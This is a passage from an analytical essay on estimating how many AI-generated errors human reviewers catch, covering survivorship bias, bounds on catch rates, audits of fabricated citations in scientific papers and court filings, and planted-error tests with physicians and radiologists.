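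Wald recognized this problem in data on returning planes. If a plane has two areas and all the hits on returning planes are in one, the enemy may never hit the other, or every hit there may be fatal. He couldn't tell which from the returning planes alone, so he needed another source of information about where shots tend to land. He suggested calculating this from the spread of the guns, or firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording the hits, much as a tester might plant errors in a reviewer's queue.

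Wald estimated the vulnerability of every part of the plane by combining the damage on returning planes with the number sent out and an assumption about where shots land. Fe (2022), in *Gone with the Planes*, says Wald's central insight was that the returning planes revealed little about vulnerability, which is true if they are considered alone.

An air force can count its losses by subtracting the planes that land from the planes that take off. Some of those planes may have been lost to engine failure, which would make hits look deadlier than they were. An office that reviews AI output also knows how many items went in, but it gets nearly all of them back, including those with missed errors, so it has to search for the missed errors, usually by rechecking a sample.

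### Bounds when some of the numbers are missing

When Wald lacked the information for a single answer, he calculated a range. For example, he dropped the assumption that all hits are equally dangerous and supposed that each hit weakens the plane, so that its chance of surviving the next one falls to between 80% and 90% of its previous value. With another set of invented figures, he calculated that the chance of surviving one hit was between 84% and 97%, and the chance of surviving five was between 9% and 15%.

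He also proposed a method for when nobody knows where shots tend to land, which is to take one part of the plane and assume that hits to all the others are harmless. In the example with 400 planes, suppose that the 39 engine hits were on 39 different planes. At worst, all 41 lost planes went down because of an engine hit, so the chance of surviving one is at least 39 out of 80, or 49%. This minimum is well below his estimate of 61%, but it needs no assumption about where shots tend to land.

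Fe connects this approach with partial identification, a method that the economist Charles Manski later developed. An analyst using it reports every value consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Stronger assumptions narrow the range, and the reader can see what each one contributes.

The same approach works for review. Suppose an office has reviewed 10,000 AI outputs and logged 120 catches. If the error rate is *p*, the catch rate is 120 / (10,000 × *p*). Each further piece of information rules out some possible catch rates.

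| What the office knows | Possible number of errors | Possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 catches among 10,000 outputs | 120 to 10,000 | 1.2% to 100% |
| In addition, 40 misses came to light later | 160 to 10,000 | 1.2% to 75% |
| In addition, the base rate is at most 8% | 160 to 800 | 15% to 75% |
| In addition, the base rate is at least 2% | 200 to 800 | 15% to 60% |

Known misses can only lower the top of the range, because they show that the reviewers missed some errors but not how many others they missed. To raise the bottom, the office needs an upper limit on the total number of errors, which no catalogue can supply.

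With the base rate between 2% and 8%, the catch rate is between 15% and 60%. That range includes reviewers who miss most errors and reviewers who catch most of them. The base rate is uncertain by a factor of four, so the catch rate is too. If the office could narrow the base rate to between 3% and 4%, the catch rate would be between 30% and 40%, which would rule out the claim that reviewers catch most errors. The office could reach that conclusion without making reviewers log anything new.

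These bounds depend on an accurate log. If reviewers leave out some of their catches, the true rate is still at least 15%, but it could be above 60%. If the office counts every rejected output as a catch, any false alarms inflate both bounds. For example, if 51 of the 120 rejected outputs were false alarms, only 69 were catches, and the range falls to between about 9% and 35%.

In their work on AI harms, Mengesha and colleagues express this kind of uncertainty more loosely. They give a central estimate and a factor by which it could be off in either direction, and treat the result as a 95% interval. A base rate of 4% with a factor of two gives the same 2% to 8%, and the catch rate becomes 30%, again within a factor of two. The endpoints are then not hard limits, because the true value should fall outside them about one time in 20. This probably describes most base rates better, since they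 rest on someone's judgement about how far a measurement from elsewhere applies.

They also recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That makes sense for the total amount of harm, which could be almost anything, but it would be too lenient for catch rates, which cannot exceed 100%. The range in the top row of the table, from 1.2% to 100%, spans a factor of 83, so the rule would allow an estimate even though the range excludes only catch rates below 1.2%.

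### When two settings can still be compared

People often care less about the exact catch rate than about whether one office, tool or review procedure does better than another, and they can sometimes learn this from a biased catalogue. Epidemiologists rely on the same logic in case-control studies, in which they recruit people with and without a disease and deliberately include a far higher proportion of sick people than the population has.

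In a hypothetical town, 200 of the 20,000 smokers and 80 of the 80,000 non-smokers have a certain disease. A researcher recruits all 280 patients but only 1% of the healthy people, about 198 smokers and 799 non-smokers. About half of the smokers in the study are ill, compared with 1% of the smokers in the town, so the study can't be used to estimate a smoker's risk. But it can be used to estimate the odds ratio, which is the odds of illness among smokers divided by the odds among non-smokers. Those odds are 200/198 and 80/799 in the study, so the ratio is about ten, as it is in the whole town. The researcher included the sick 100 times as often as the healthy in both groups, so the factor of 100 cancels in the division.

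For AI review, the two groups are two offices, and catches and misses replace sick and healthy people. The ratio of the offices' odds in the catalogue equals the ratio of their true odds if *a*/*b* is the same in both offices, even if the probabilities themselves differ between offices. For example, one office might publish its catches at a tenth of the other's rate, as long as its misses also become public at a tenth of the other's rate.

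Suppose 1,000 errors reach each office. Office A catches 60% of them and Office B catches 30%. In both offices, a catch has a 10% chance of entering the catalogue and a miss has a 0.5% chance. The last column shows what happens if Office B starts to publicise its catches, raising their chance of entry to 40%, and nothing else changes.

| | Office A | Office B | Office B with publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
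| True catch rate | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Catches in the catalogue | 60 | 30 | 120 |
| Expected misses in the catalogue | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Share of catches | 97% | 90% | 97% |
| Catches per miss | 30 | 8.6 | 34 |

Before the publicity, the catalogue shows 30 catches per miss for Office A and 8.6 for Office B, an odds ratio of 3.5. The true odds are 1.5 and 0.43, so the true odds ratio is also 3.5. The catalogued shares of catches, 97% and 90%, are still misleading, because they make both offices look excellent and only slightly different when Office A catches twice as many errors as Office B.

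Once Office B publicises its catches, the odds ratio falls to about 0.9. Office B now appears slightly better than Office A, although its reviewers still miss 700 errors out of 1,000. The apparent odds ratio is the true one multiplied by Office A's *a*/*b* and divided by Office B's, so a fourfold difference in publicity hides a real 3.5-fold difference in the odds of catching an error. Similarly, if Office A publicised more of its misses, its record would look worse even if its reviewing hadn't changed.

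Even a correct odds ratio does not give the catch rates. A ratio of 3.5 fits rates of 60% and 30%, 95% and 84%, or 10% and 3%. Knowing which of two review procedures catches more may be enough to choose between them, but deciding whether either is safe enough requires the rates.

The small number of misses again makes the estimate imprecise. With 60 catches and 2 misses in one office and 30 catches and 3.5 misses in the other, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 0.6 to 21. The catalogue therefore could not establish which office was better even if *a*/*b* were the same in both offices. More catches would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the five or six misses. If both collections admit only catches, the odds ratio cannot be calculated.

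Equal *a*/*b* is most plausible if the same people collect cases in the same way from similar settings, such as two teams in one company that use the same tool and log. It is hard to believe if the offices choose what to publish, particularly if one of them sells its review service.

Comparisons between years raise the same issue. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends in recorded harm are more trustworthy than totals, because a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out. If the press reports one case in 100 in both years, a doubling of reports means a doubling of cases. An odds ratio is a little more robust than a trend in counts, because a general rise in press interest doesn't change it as long as reporting of catches and misses rises by the same proportion. But a new review programme may well come with an announcement and a few success stories, so *a* can rise between the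 "before" and "after" periods that someone wants to compare.

Incident recording can be unstable. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for entries on chatbots and self-harm and found two from 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 from 2025. The 12 included three reports of safety tests and three composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. An AI system estimated that the entries represented 2 harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The composite accounts presumably supplied most of that increase, so much of the apparent trend may depend on what a few organisations chose to say about many people at once.

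## What do full audits of fabricated citations show?

Finding the errors that a reviewer missed usually means repeating the review. Invented references are an exception, because software can check whether each cited work exists, even if no one has questioned it. In 2026, several teams checked large collections of scientific papers this way and found invented references that nobody had noticed.

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) defines a fabricated reference as one whose title matches no publication. Language models are probably the main source, but some fabricated references come from deliberate fraud or from paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers. The definition excludes real papers cited for claims they don't contain, and the two largest audits did not check for that error.

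### Fabrication as an excess over the old mismatch rate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities), which are all servers for preprints, or papers not yet peer reviewed. The rest were a random tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of published biomedical research.

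The team looked up each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. Most of the other 4.9% were not fakes. Some cited a web page or a report, and in others the software had garbled the title when extracting it. A language model set aside references that were unlikely to be academic, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Cleaning up the remaining titles and searching again cut it to 1.54%. The team then searched Google Scholar for the rest.

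An unmatched reference may still be real. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 828 cases where the authors listed in a computing paper's reference did not match the publisher's database. In 229 of them, the printed reference was correct and the database entry was wrong.

Zhao and colleagues therefore don't label any single reference as fake. They compare the unmatched rate with what it was before people had language models. It was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply, and they attribute the excess to fabrication. Suppose that 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025 (these two figures are invented). Ordinary causes would still explain about 1.0%, so about 0.4% of the references are fabricated. Among 100,000 references there would be 1,400 without a match, of which about 400 are fabricated, and nobody needs to know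 which 400. If *u*₀ is the old unmatched rate and *u*₁ the new one, the fabricated share is

*h* = (*u*₁ − *u*₀) / (1 − *u*₀).

The team used a regression to make this comparison for each source:

| Source | References checked | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
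| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The last number is presumably scaled up from the sample to the whole archive. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 2025 papers in these four sources contain 146,932 fabricated references, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year.

The method depends on ordinary mismatches staying as common as before. If authors cited more works that the databases don't cover, or if the databases took longer to add new papers, the excess would grow even without fabrication. Such changes probably explain little of the rise, because the excess is larger in arXiv subfields where more of the writing shows signs of AI use (a correlation of 0.44), and the same holds for individual papers.

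The team could also have mistaken fabricated references for real ones, because in the last step it accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it consistently. An invented reference that enough authors have copied from one another would pass this test. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them, so this kind of audit may get harder as fabricated references spread.

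### What moderators and referees let through

Audits usually cover only papers that passed review. Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators, assisted by automated screening, had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent citations passed moderation and appeared on the site. Someone who had only the rejected manuscripts would miss this and see thousands of papers with unusually bad reference lists, all stopped by moderators. Comparing these with accepted manuscripts makes moderation look even better, since it shows that moderators reject the right papers more often than chance would.

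Both findings can be true because moderators accept most of what they receive. If rejected manuscripts contained 5.6% of all submitted references, and their fabrication rate was 4.5 times that of accepted papers, they would contain about 21% of the fabricated references. The other 79% would be in accepted papers.

Moderation therefore stopped about 21% of the fabricated references, but moderators may have noticed fewer, because they may have rejected many of these manuscripts for other faults without looking at the references. The estimate also covers moderation only up to 2025, and arXiv has since begun to respond more strictly to invented references, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026).

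Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the hallucinated references. Referees and editors caught at most the other 14.7%, since authors may have removed some of those themselves.

Journals may do better than this suggests, because the tracing covers only preprints that a journal eventually published. This introduces survivorship bias, since the sample excludes any paper that one journal rejected because of its references and no other journal accepted. Some of the traced references may also have been real but hard to match, so nobody had reason to remove them.

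*Fabricated citations* also compared different papers, and found fabricated references about twice as often in preprints on medRxiv, a medical server, as in peer-reviewed articles. The rates were 37.2 and 16.4 per 10,000, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), so the rate in peer-reviewed articles was 56% lower. This comparison allows for rejections, which the tracing leaves out, but the people who post on medRxiv may also differ from those who publish in journals. Neither 15% nor 56% is a catch rate for referees, and the gap between them shows how much the result depends on what happens to rejected papers.

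A journal's prestige is only loosely related to its rate of fabricated citations. Zhao and colleagues found the lowest rates in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and the highest in the bottom tenth, but the rates in between varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

### A second audit with a much smaller total

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, started looking for fabricated references after one got into his own commentary. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish the text and had checked every citation because he knew that chatbots invent things. A journal editor still questioned a reference that turned out not to exist. The case would fit well in a collection of successful catches, but Topaz wanted to know how many such references get into print.

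His team covered about 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central made openly available between January 2023 and February 2026. The papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) or a PubMed number that the software could check. The software fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference. If the two didn't match, the reference went through several filters and then a search of PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted as fabricated if its title turned up in none of them, and as an ordinary mistake otherwise.

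CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, so a list of notorious papers would give a poor idea of what a referee has to spot.

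Hardly anyone had caught these errors after publication either. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. A list of corrections and retractions could therefore have included at most about 56 of the 2,810 papers.

The audit by Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 in a single year. Zhao and colleagues covered more sources, but that explains only part of the gap, because PubMed Central alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of their monthly total. For the end of 2025, Topaz and colleagues report 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in the same archive were fabricated. At about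 51 references per paper, that is nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, or 27 times as many.

The references that Topaz and colleagues could not check probably explain much of the difference. About 28.5 million, or 23%, had no usable identifier. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report suspected that the most blatant fakes were among these, pointing to a materials science paper with at least nine apparently invented references whose DOIs led nowhere. Identifiers often get into the archive when a publisher's software matches a reference to a real record, and an invented reference usually has no record to match.

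The two results would agree if fabrication were much more common among the unchecked references than among the checked ones. In late 2025, Topaz and colleagues' rate was about 0.013% of the references they checked. For the overall rate to reach 0.27%, about 1.1% of the unchecked references would have to be fabricated. That is plausible, but neither audit measured it.

The audits also treat doubtful cases differently. Topaz and colleagues count a reference only if it fails every test, so they exclude fakes that resemble something real. Zhao and colleagues count any rise in unmatched titles, which can include real works with badly distorted titles. The true number of fabricated references in PubMed Central is therefore probably between their estimates, and closer to Zhao and colleagues' if invented references rarely have working identifiers. Any estimate of how many errors peer review missed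 must allow for a 27-fold uncertainty, even for the easiest kind of error to count.

### Audits of accepted conference papers

Computer science researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where referees decide which papers to accept. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged 4,104 of 741,656 citations as suspicious, and the team then checked the 2,950 papers containing them by hand. They found at least one fabricated reference in 295 papers, or 1.65% of all the papers examined. The share rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP 2025.

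Hand-checking found no fabricated reference in nine in ten of the flagged papers. Among papers with only one flagged citation, about 5% had a fabricated reference. Sakai and colleagues call their count a lower bound. The software considered only citations that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, and the team gave papers the benefit of the doubt.

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. It identified 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned. Three to five referees had read each paper. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 66 of the citations as wholly invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details, such as a real team of authors credited with a paper they never wrote. He argues that referees missed the fabricated citations because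 each combined several features that made it look genuine.

All 100 of these citations got past the referees, though, so they can't show whether the fakes that referees caught were any less convincing. Abraham Wald had the same problem when he could inspect only the aircraft that returned from combat. Some of the 100 were not convincing at all. One listed its author as "Firstname Lastname" and included a note that the web address would follow, so any referee who missed it had probably not read the reference list.

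These conference audits count the fabricated citations that referees missed but not the ones they caught, while a collection of success stories does the reverse. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions, and nobody scanned the 16,285 that it did not accept. The accepted papers would look the same whether referees had spotted 50 fabricated citations among the submissions, for a catch rate of at most 33%, or 900, for a rate of up to 90%.

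| Audit | What the team checked | Fabrications found | Did it include rejected work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 | Yes, for arXiv |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million references in biomedical papers | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers | No |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 papers on language processing | 295 papers | No |
| GPTZero's data in Ansari | 4,841 NeurIPS papers | 100 references in 53 papers | No |

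Conference organisers can also catch fabricated citations that referees miss. Badalova and Mayr report that in 2026 the ACL conference checked the final versions of its accepted papers before publishing them and found citations to non-existent work in more than 100.

### How far the objections go

In fairness to moderators and referees, nobody asked them to check every reference. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that arXiv's moderation is not designed to audit reference lists. A referee's main job is to judge whether the research is sound, and a paper may have 50 references. The audits therefore do not show what share of fabrications people would catch if they looked up every reference. That share could be very high, since a lookup takes about a minute.

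This objection is a good reason not to blame the referees, but it gives little reason to rely on them. An organisation that counts on human review needs to know what its reviewers catch in practice, given the time and instructions they have. Before the audits, a reader might reasonably have assumed that several experts would notice a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

The audits also can't detect errors that authors caught before submitting their work. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) recounts how a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer in May 2026 over a brief, written with the chatbot Claude, that contained seven false or misrepresented quotations. The lawyer said that a law clerk had already caught other invented quotations in the first draft, and that he had then asked Claude to fix the errors and filed the result without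 reading it. The clerk's catch became public only because the filed brief still contained errors.

Authors may catch nearly all fabricated references or very few. In experiments between 2023 and 2025, language models invented 20% to 91% of the references they supplied, according to Zhao and colleagues. Suppose that models invent half of the references they suggest and that 0.4% of the references in submitted manuscripts are fabricated. If models suggested 1% of all references, 0.5% were fabricated before authors checked them, and authors removed only a fifth of those. If models suggested 20%, 10% were fabricated, and authors removed about 96% of those. Nobody knows how many references authors got from a model, so the published papers are consistent with either removal rate.

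Detection tools also make mistakes. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 hand-verified references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 bad ones. In a big audit, even a very low rate of wrong flags would badly distort the count. A tool that wrongly flagged one reference in 1,000 would flag about 111,000 by mistake in Zhao and colleagues' data, not far short of their estimate of fabricated references for all of 2025. Comparing the unmatched rate with an earlier baseline avoids this problem as long as the tool's error rate stays the same.

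Topaz and colleagues used filtering and put their system's precision at 91%, so about 9% of the 4,046 references counted as fabricated, or some 360, may not be. Precision does not measure how many fabrications the system missed. The team tested the system on 500 records, but Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that their letter lacked considerable detail about its methods.

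Zhao and colleagues argue that science is close to the best case for catching fabricated citations, because it has good databases and several layers of review, and that legal filings, clinical notes and policy reports are likely to be worse. They may be right about clinical notes, where there is no database to search. Courts are harder to predict because a lawyer can embarrass an opponent by finding a fake reference in their brief, whereas a scientific referee gains nothing by finding one. That incentive does not always work. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court sanctioned a party for fabricated citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, reasoning that the other side should have caught them itself.

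### Charlotin's database and the rate of 0.002%

The main source for court filings is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It mainly covers confirmed cases, but Charlotin also includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use and the court did not confirm it. He calls including them a judgement on his part. Members of the public help to supply the cases.

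The database has grown quickly. It had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives a count of 2,203 in October 2026, including 1,264 from that year, and Williams gives a more recent figure of over 2,293. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves.

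Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) divides 955 American cases in the database by the roughly 40 million cases filed in the United States since January 2023. The result is one in about 41,000, or 0.002%, and Clio, which sells legal software with AI features, describes hallucinations as extraordinarily rare. The rate can't support that conclusion because, as Clio acknowledges, the count includes only hallucinations that somebody caught, and most of the filings may not have involved AI.

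A fabricated citation enters the numerator only if it passes filters like those for incident databases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many hallucinations probably go unnoticed and that courts don't mention many of the ones people notice. The great majority of decisions also come from state trial courts and never appear in the databases people search.

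The 0.002% is therefore the share of cases with a fabricated citation multiplied by the chance that the database includes such a case. If the database included every such case, the share would be 0.002%. If 1% of American cases contained a fabricated citation, there would be 400,000 of them, the database would include about one in 420, and Clio's calculation would still give 0.002%. If judges became better at spotting fabrications, the apparent hallucination rate would rise.

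The denominator of 40 million cases is also a problem. Many lawsuits end without anyone filing a brief that cites case law, so they offer no opportunity for a fabricated citation. To calculate an error rate for AI-assisted filings, we would need the number of those filings, and one case can include many. To calculate a catch rate, we would need the number of filings with fabricated citations that reached the court, which is unknown but much smaller than 40 million. The 0.002% figure is therefore neither rate. We can call it a minimum for the error rate among AI-assisted filings only if we assume that there are no more of those filings than cases.

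The database's rapid growth is hard to interpret for similar reasons. More fabrication probably explains much of it, but the lack of newly discovered older cases doesn't prove that. eDiscovery Today asks why, if people have simply become better at spotting fabrications, they haven't also found many more from 2023 and 2024. The reason is that a case enters the database when a court rules on it, and hardly anybody goes back to check the citations in a brief from a lawsuit that ended two years ago.

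Inclusion rules also affect the count. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached 100 British cases in October 2026 by counting suspected cases along with confirmed ones. Charlotin's database had 59 from Britain earlier in the year.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used the database to study who makes these errors. She found that in 114 American cases involving lawyers, 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Half of the 34 cases that named a tool involved ChatGPT. She concludes that the typical culprit is a small practice using ChatGPT for a plaintiff. That may be true, but she does not compare these figures with small firms' share of all court filings or with the share of lawyers who use ChatGPT. If small firms wrote 90% of the AI-assisted briefs, these briefs would be no more likely than those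 from large firms to end up in the database. Large firms may also have more people to catch errors before filing, so their AI tools could be just as unreliable.

### An audit that would measure the courts' catch rate

An audit of filings should begin with a defined set of documents, such as every brief and motion filed in a given group of courts in one quarter that cites at least one case. The set has to include filings in state trial courts and filings by people without lawyers. The auditors would draw a random sample and use software to look up every citation in it, whether or not anyone had complained. Two people would then independently check each citation that the software could not match.

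The auditors would also need a sample of briefs from before language models spread, to measure how often citations were wrong then. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, ran an AI citation checker on such briefs and found several errors. As in the scientific audits, only the excess over that earlier error rate would be evidence of AI fabrication.

A full audit of court filings would give the share that contain a fabricated citation. To get the courts' catch rate, the auditors would follow each affected filing through the court record until the ruling and check whether the opponent or the judge had raised the problem by then. They would also have to allow for problems that the lawyers settled privately by email, as nearly happened in *Lacey*.

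The sample would have to be large to estimate the courts' catch rate precisely. If 1% of filings contained a fabrication, a sample of 2,000 would include about 20 such filings, enough to put the true share between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. But if the courts had caught 5 of those 20, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from 9% to 49%. With 10,000 filings and 25 of 100 caught, the interval would run from 17% to 35%.

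Software can do some of the checking. Free Law Project, the non-profit that employs Hicks, offers free tools for checking citations against court records. Liu and colleagues tested an AI agent based on GPT-5, a 2025 model, on excerpts from briefs and other legal statements, some with errors the researchers had planted. The agent found 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Newer models may do better. Some real decisions are available only in commercial databases, so a failed search in a free one does not prove that a case is invented.

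Nobody seems to have published an audit like this, though a court or a legal data company could have done one privately. The closest thing so far is a study, cited by Williams, that ran an AI-text detector on a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints. The detector flagged AI-generated text in about 1% of complaints from 2023 and about 18% of those from 2026. The study used the right kind of documents, but it looked for AI-generated text and did not check whether the citations were real.

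## What catch rates do tests with planted errors find?

Software can look up a citation, but no database records whether a patient mentioned chest pain or whether a drafted reply gives safe advice. To measure how often reviewers catch errors that software can't look up, a tester can plant some before the review begins. The number of planted errors is then the denominator.

The 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between automated systems run by the American defence research agency DARPA, included 63 planted vulnerabilities. Ghanem (2026) reports in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that the finalists' systems found 54 of them, or 86%. The systems also found 18 genuine flaws, but no catch rate can be calculated for these because nobody knows how many there were in total.

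### How to run the test

Suppose an office wants to test the people who review its AI outputs. A tester checks 1,000 outputs and corrects any errors. She then plants one known error in each of 100 outputs, lists her changes, and returns all 1,000 to the reviewers' usual queue. The reviewers work with their normal tools, instructions and deadlines, and she compares their decisions with her list. A reviewer who fixes a comma but leaves a planted wrong dose has missed the error. If the outputs are for real use, the tester also has to remove any planted errors the reviewers missed before anyone acts on the outputs.

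The tester needs both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. In the first made-up example, the reviewers make 60 catches and 45 false alarms. Their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 69%, and their false-alarm rate is 5%, with an interval from 3.8% to 6.6%. If the tester had planted only 20 errors and the reviewers had caught 12, the catch rate would still be 60%, but its interval would run from 39% to 78%.

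Those intervals treat every catch or miss as independent. If ten reviewers all see the same ten errors, there are 100 results but only ten different errors, so the results provide little evidence about how the reviewers would handle an eleventh.

The first step, making sure the other outputs are correct, takes more work than it seems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 clinical notes that clinicians had written as reference answers for two public collections of medical consultations. Every note had material discrepancies with the transcript of its consultation, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. If a tester plants an error in such a note without first fixing the errors already there, a reviewer who corrects one of those will appear to have raised a false alarm.

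### Results from medicine

In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each reply before "sending" it. The researchers checked whether the edits removed the errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics reports that at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, so at most seven of the 20 caught any given error.

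Fox and colleagues put the catch rate in this experiment at about a quarter to a third, both for omissions and for factual errors. The similarity is a little surprising because O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) suggest in *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, that omissions may be especially hard to spot, as Williams did for legal research. But with only four errors, one unusually easy omission could hide a real difference. A catch rate of one-third means about 27 catches in 80 chances, which gives an interval from 24% to 45% if all 80 were independent. The catch rate for other errors in other drafts is much more uncertain.

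Radiologists did better at proofreading hospital reports. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted 64 errors in 50 of 100 emergency reports from a Chinese hospital. The errors included confusing left with right, dropping a word such as "no" before "fracture", and changing a date or a unit. The reports were not AI drafts, and the 12 radiologists checked them without the images.

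The radiologists caught 65% of the errors overall. Individual rates ranged from 36% (95% interval 25% to 49%) for a resident, a doctor still in training, to 94% (95% interval 84% to 98%) for a senior radiologist. Adding up the published counts gives catch rates of 81% for the four senior radiologists, 68% for the four attending radiologists, who rank below them, and 45% for the four residents. The radiologists caught about 73% of left–right confusions, 62% of omissions, and 55% of errors in details such as dates and units.

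Each radiologist also wrongly flagged something in 2 to 8 of the 100 reports. Fifty of the reports had no planted errors, so if all the wrong flags were in those, the false-alarm rates were 4% to 16%.

The radiologists often caught different errors. Two of the attending radiologists, who caught 69% and 66%, agreed with each other hardly more than chance would predict. If their catches were statistically independent, together they caught about 89% of the errors. An office that has two people read every output might therefore catch many more errors than either reader would alone, provided the second reader doesn't simply trust the first.

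A third experiment used an AI's natural errors instead of planted ones. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave three clinicians AI-written summaries of medical consultations and hospital records, along with the source text, and asked them to highlight important content missing from the summaries. In the 38 reviews without software help, the clinicians on average found 50.4% of the omissions and took 11.4 minutes per review.

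The omission labels came from a language model, which used a human-written summary as a guide to what mattered. For the hospital records, it labelled nearly half of the source sentences as important and missing, or more than 50 per record. Some of the clinicians' misses may therefore have been disagreements about what belongs in a summary. Two clinicians who labelled a sample of the documents themselves did not fully agree with each other.

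| | Reviewers | Material | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | 18 AI-drafted replies to patients | 4 planted | About a third |
| Bedi and colleagues | 3 clinicians | AI summaries, in 38 reviews without software help | The AI's own omissions | 50% |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists | 100 hospital reports | 64 planted | 36% to 94%, or 65% overall |

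These studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between a third and 65% to any one difference. The radiologists knew they were looking for errors, while the physicians were answering messages. Many of the radiologists' errors were contradictions within a report, such as a left finger in the findings and a right finger in the conclusion. To notice an error in a drafted reply, a physician may need to check the patient's record or know the medicine.

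O'Kane and colleagues cite research with an apparently better result, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those are percentages of notes, reviewers removed every significant error from nearly nine in ten of the affected notes. Speech-recognition mistakes may be easier to catch because they often leave a sentence that makes no sense, whereas language models write fluently even when they are wrong.

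Some studies report accuracy instead of a catch rate, which can sound more reassuring. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which two physicians judged whether clinical notes contained an error and were right 81% and 69% of the time. If half of the notes in such a test contain an error, a physician who catches only 40% of the errors and raises no false alarms will be right 70% of the time.

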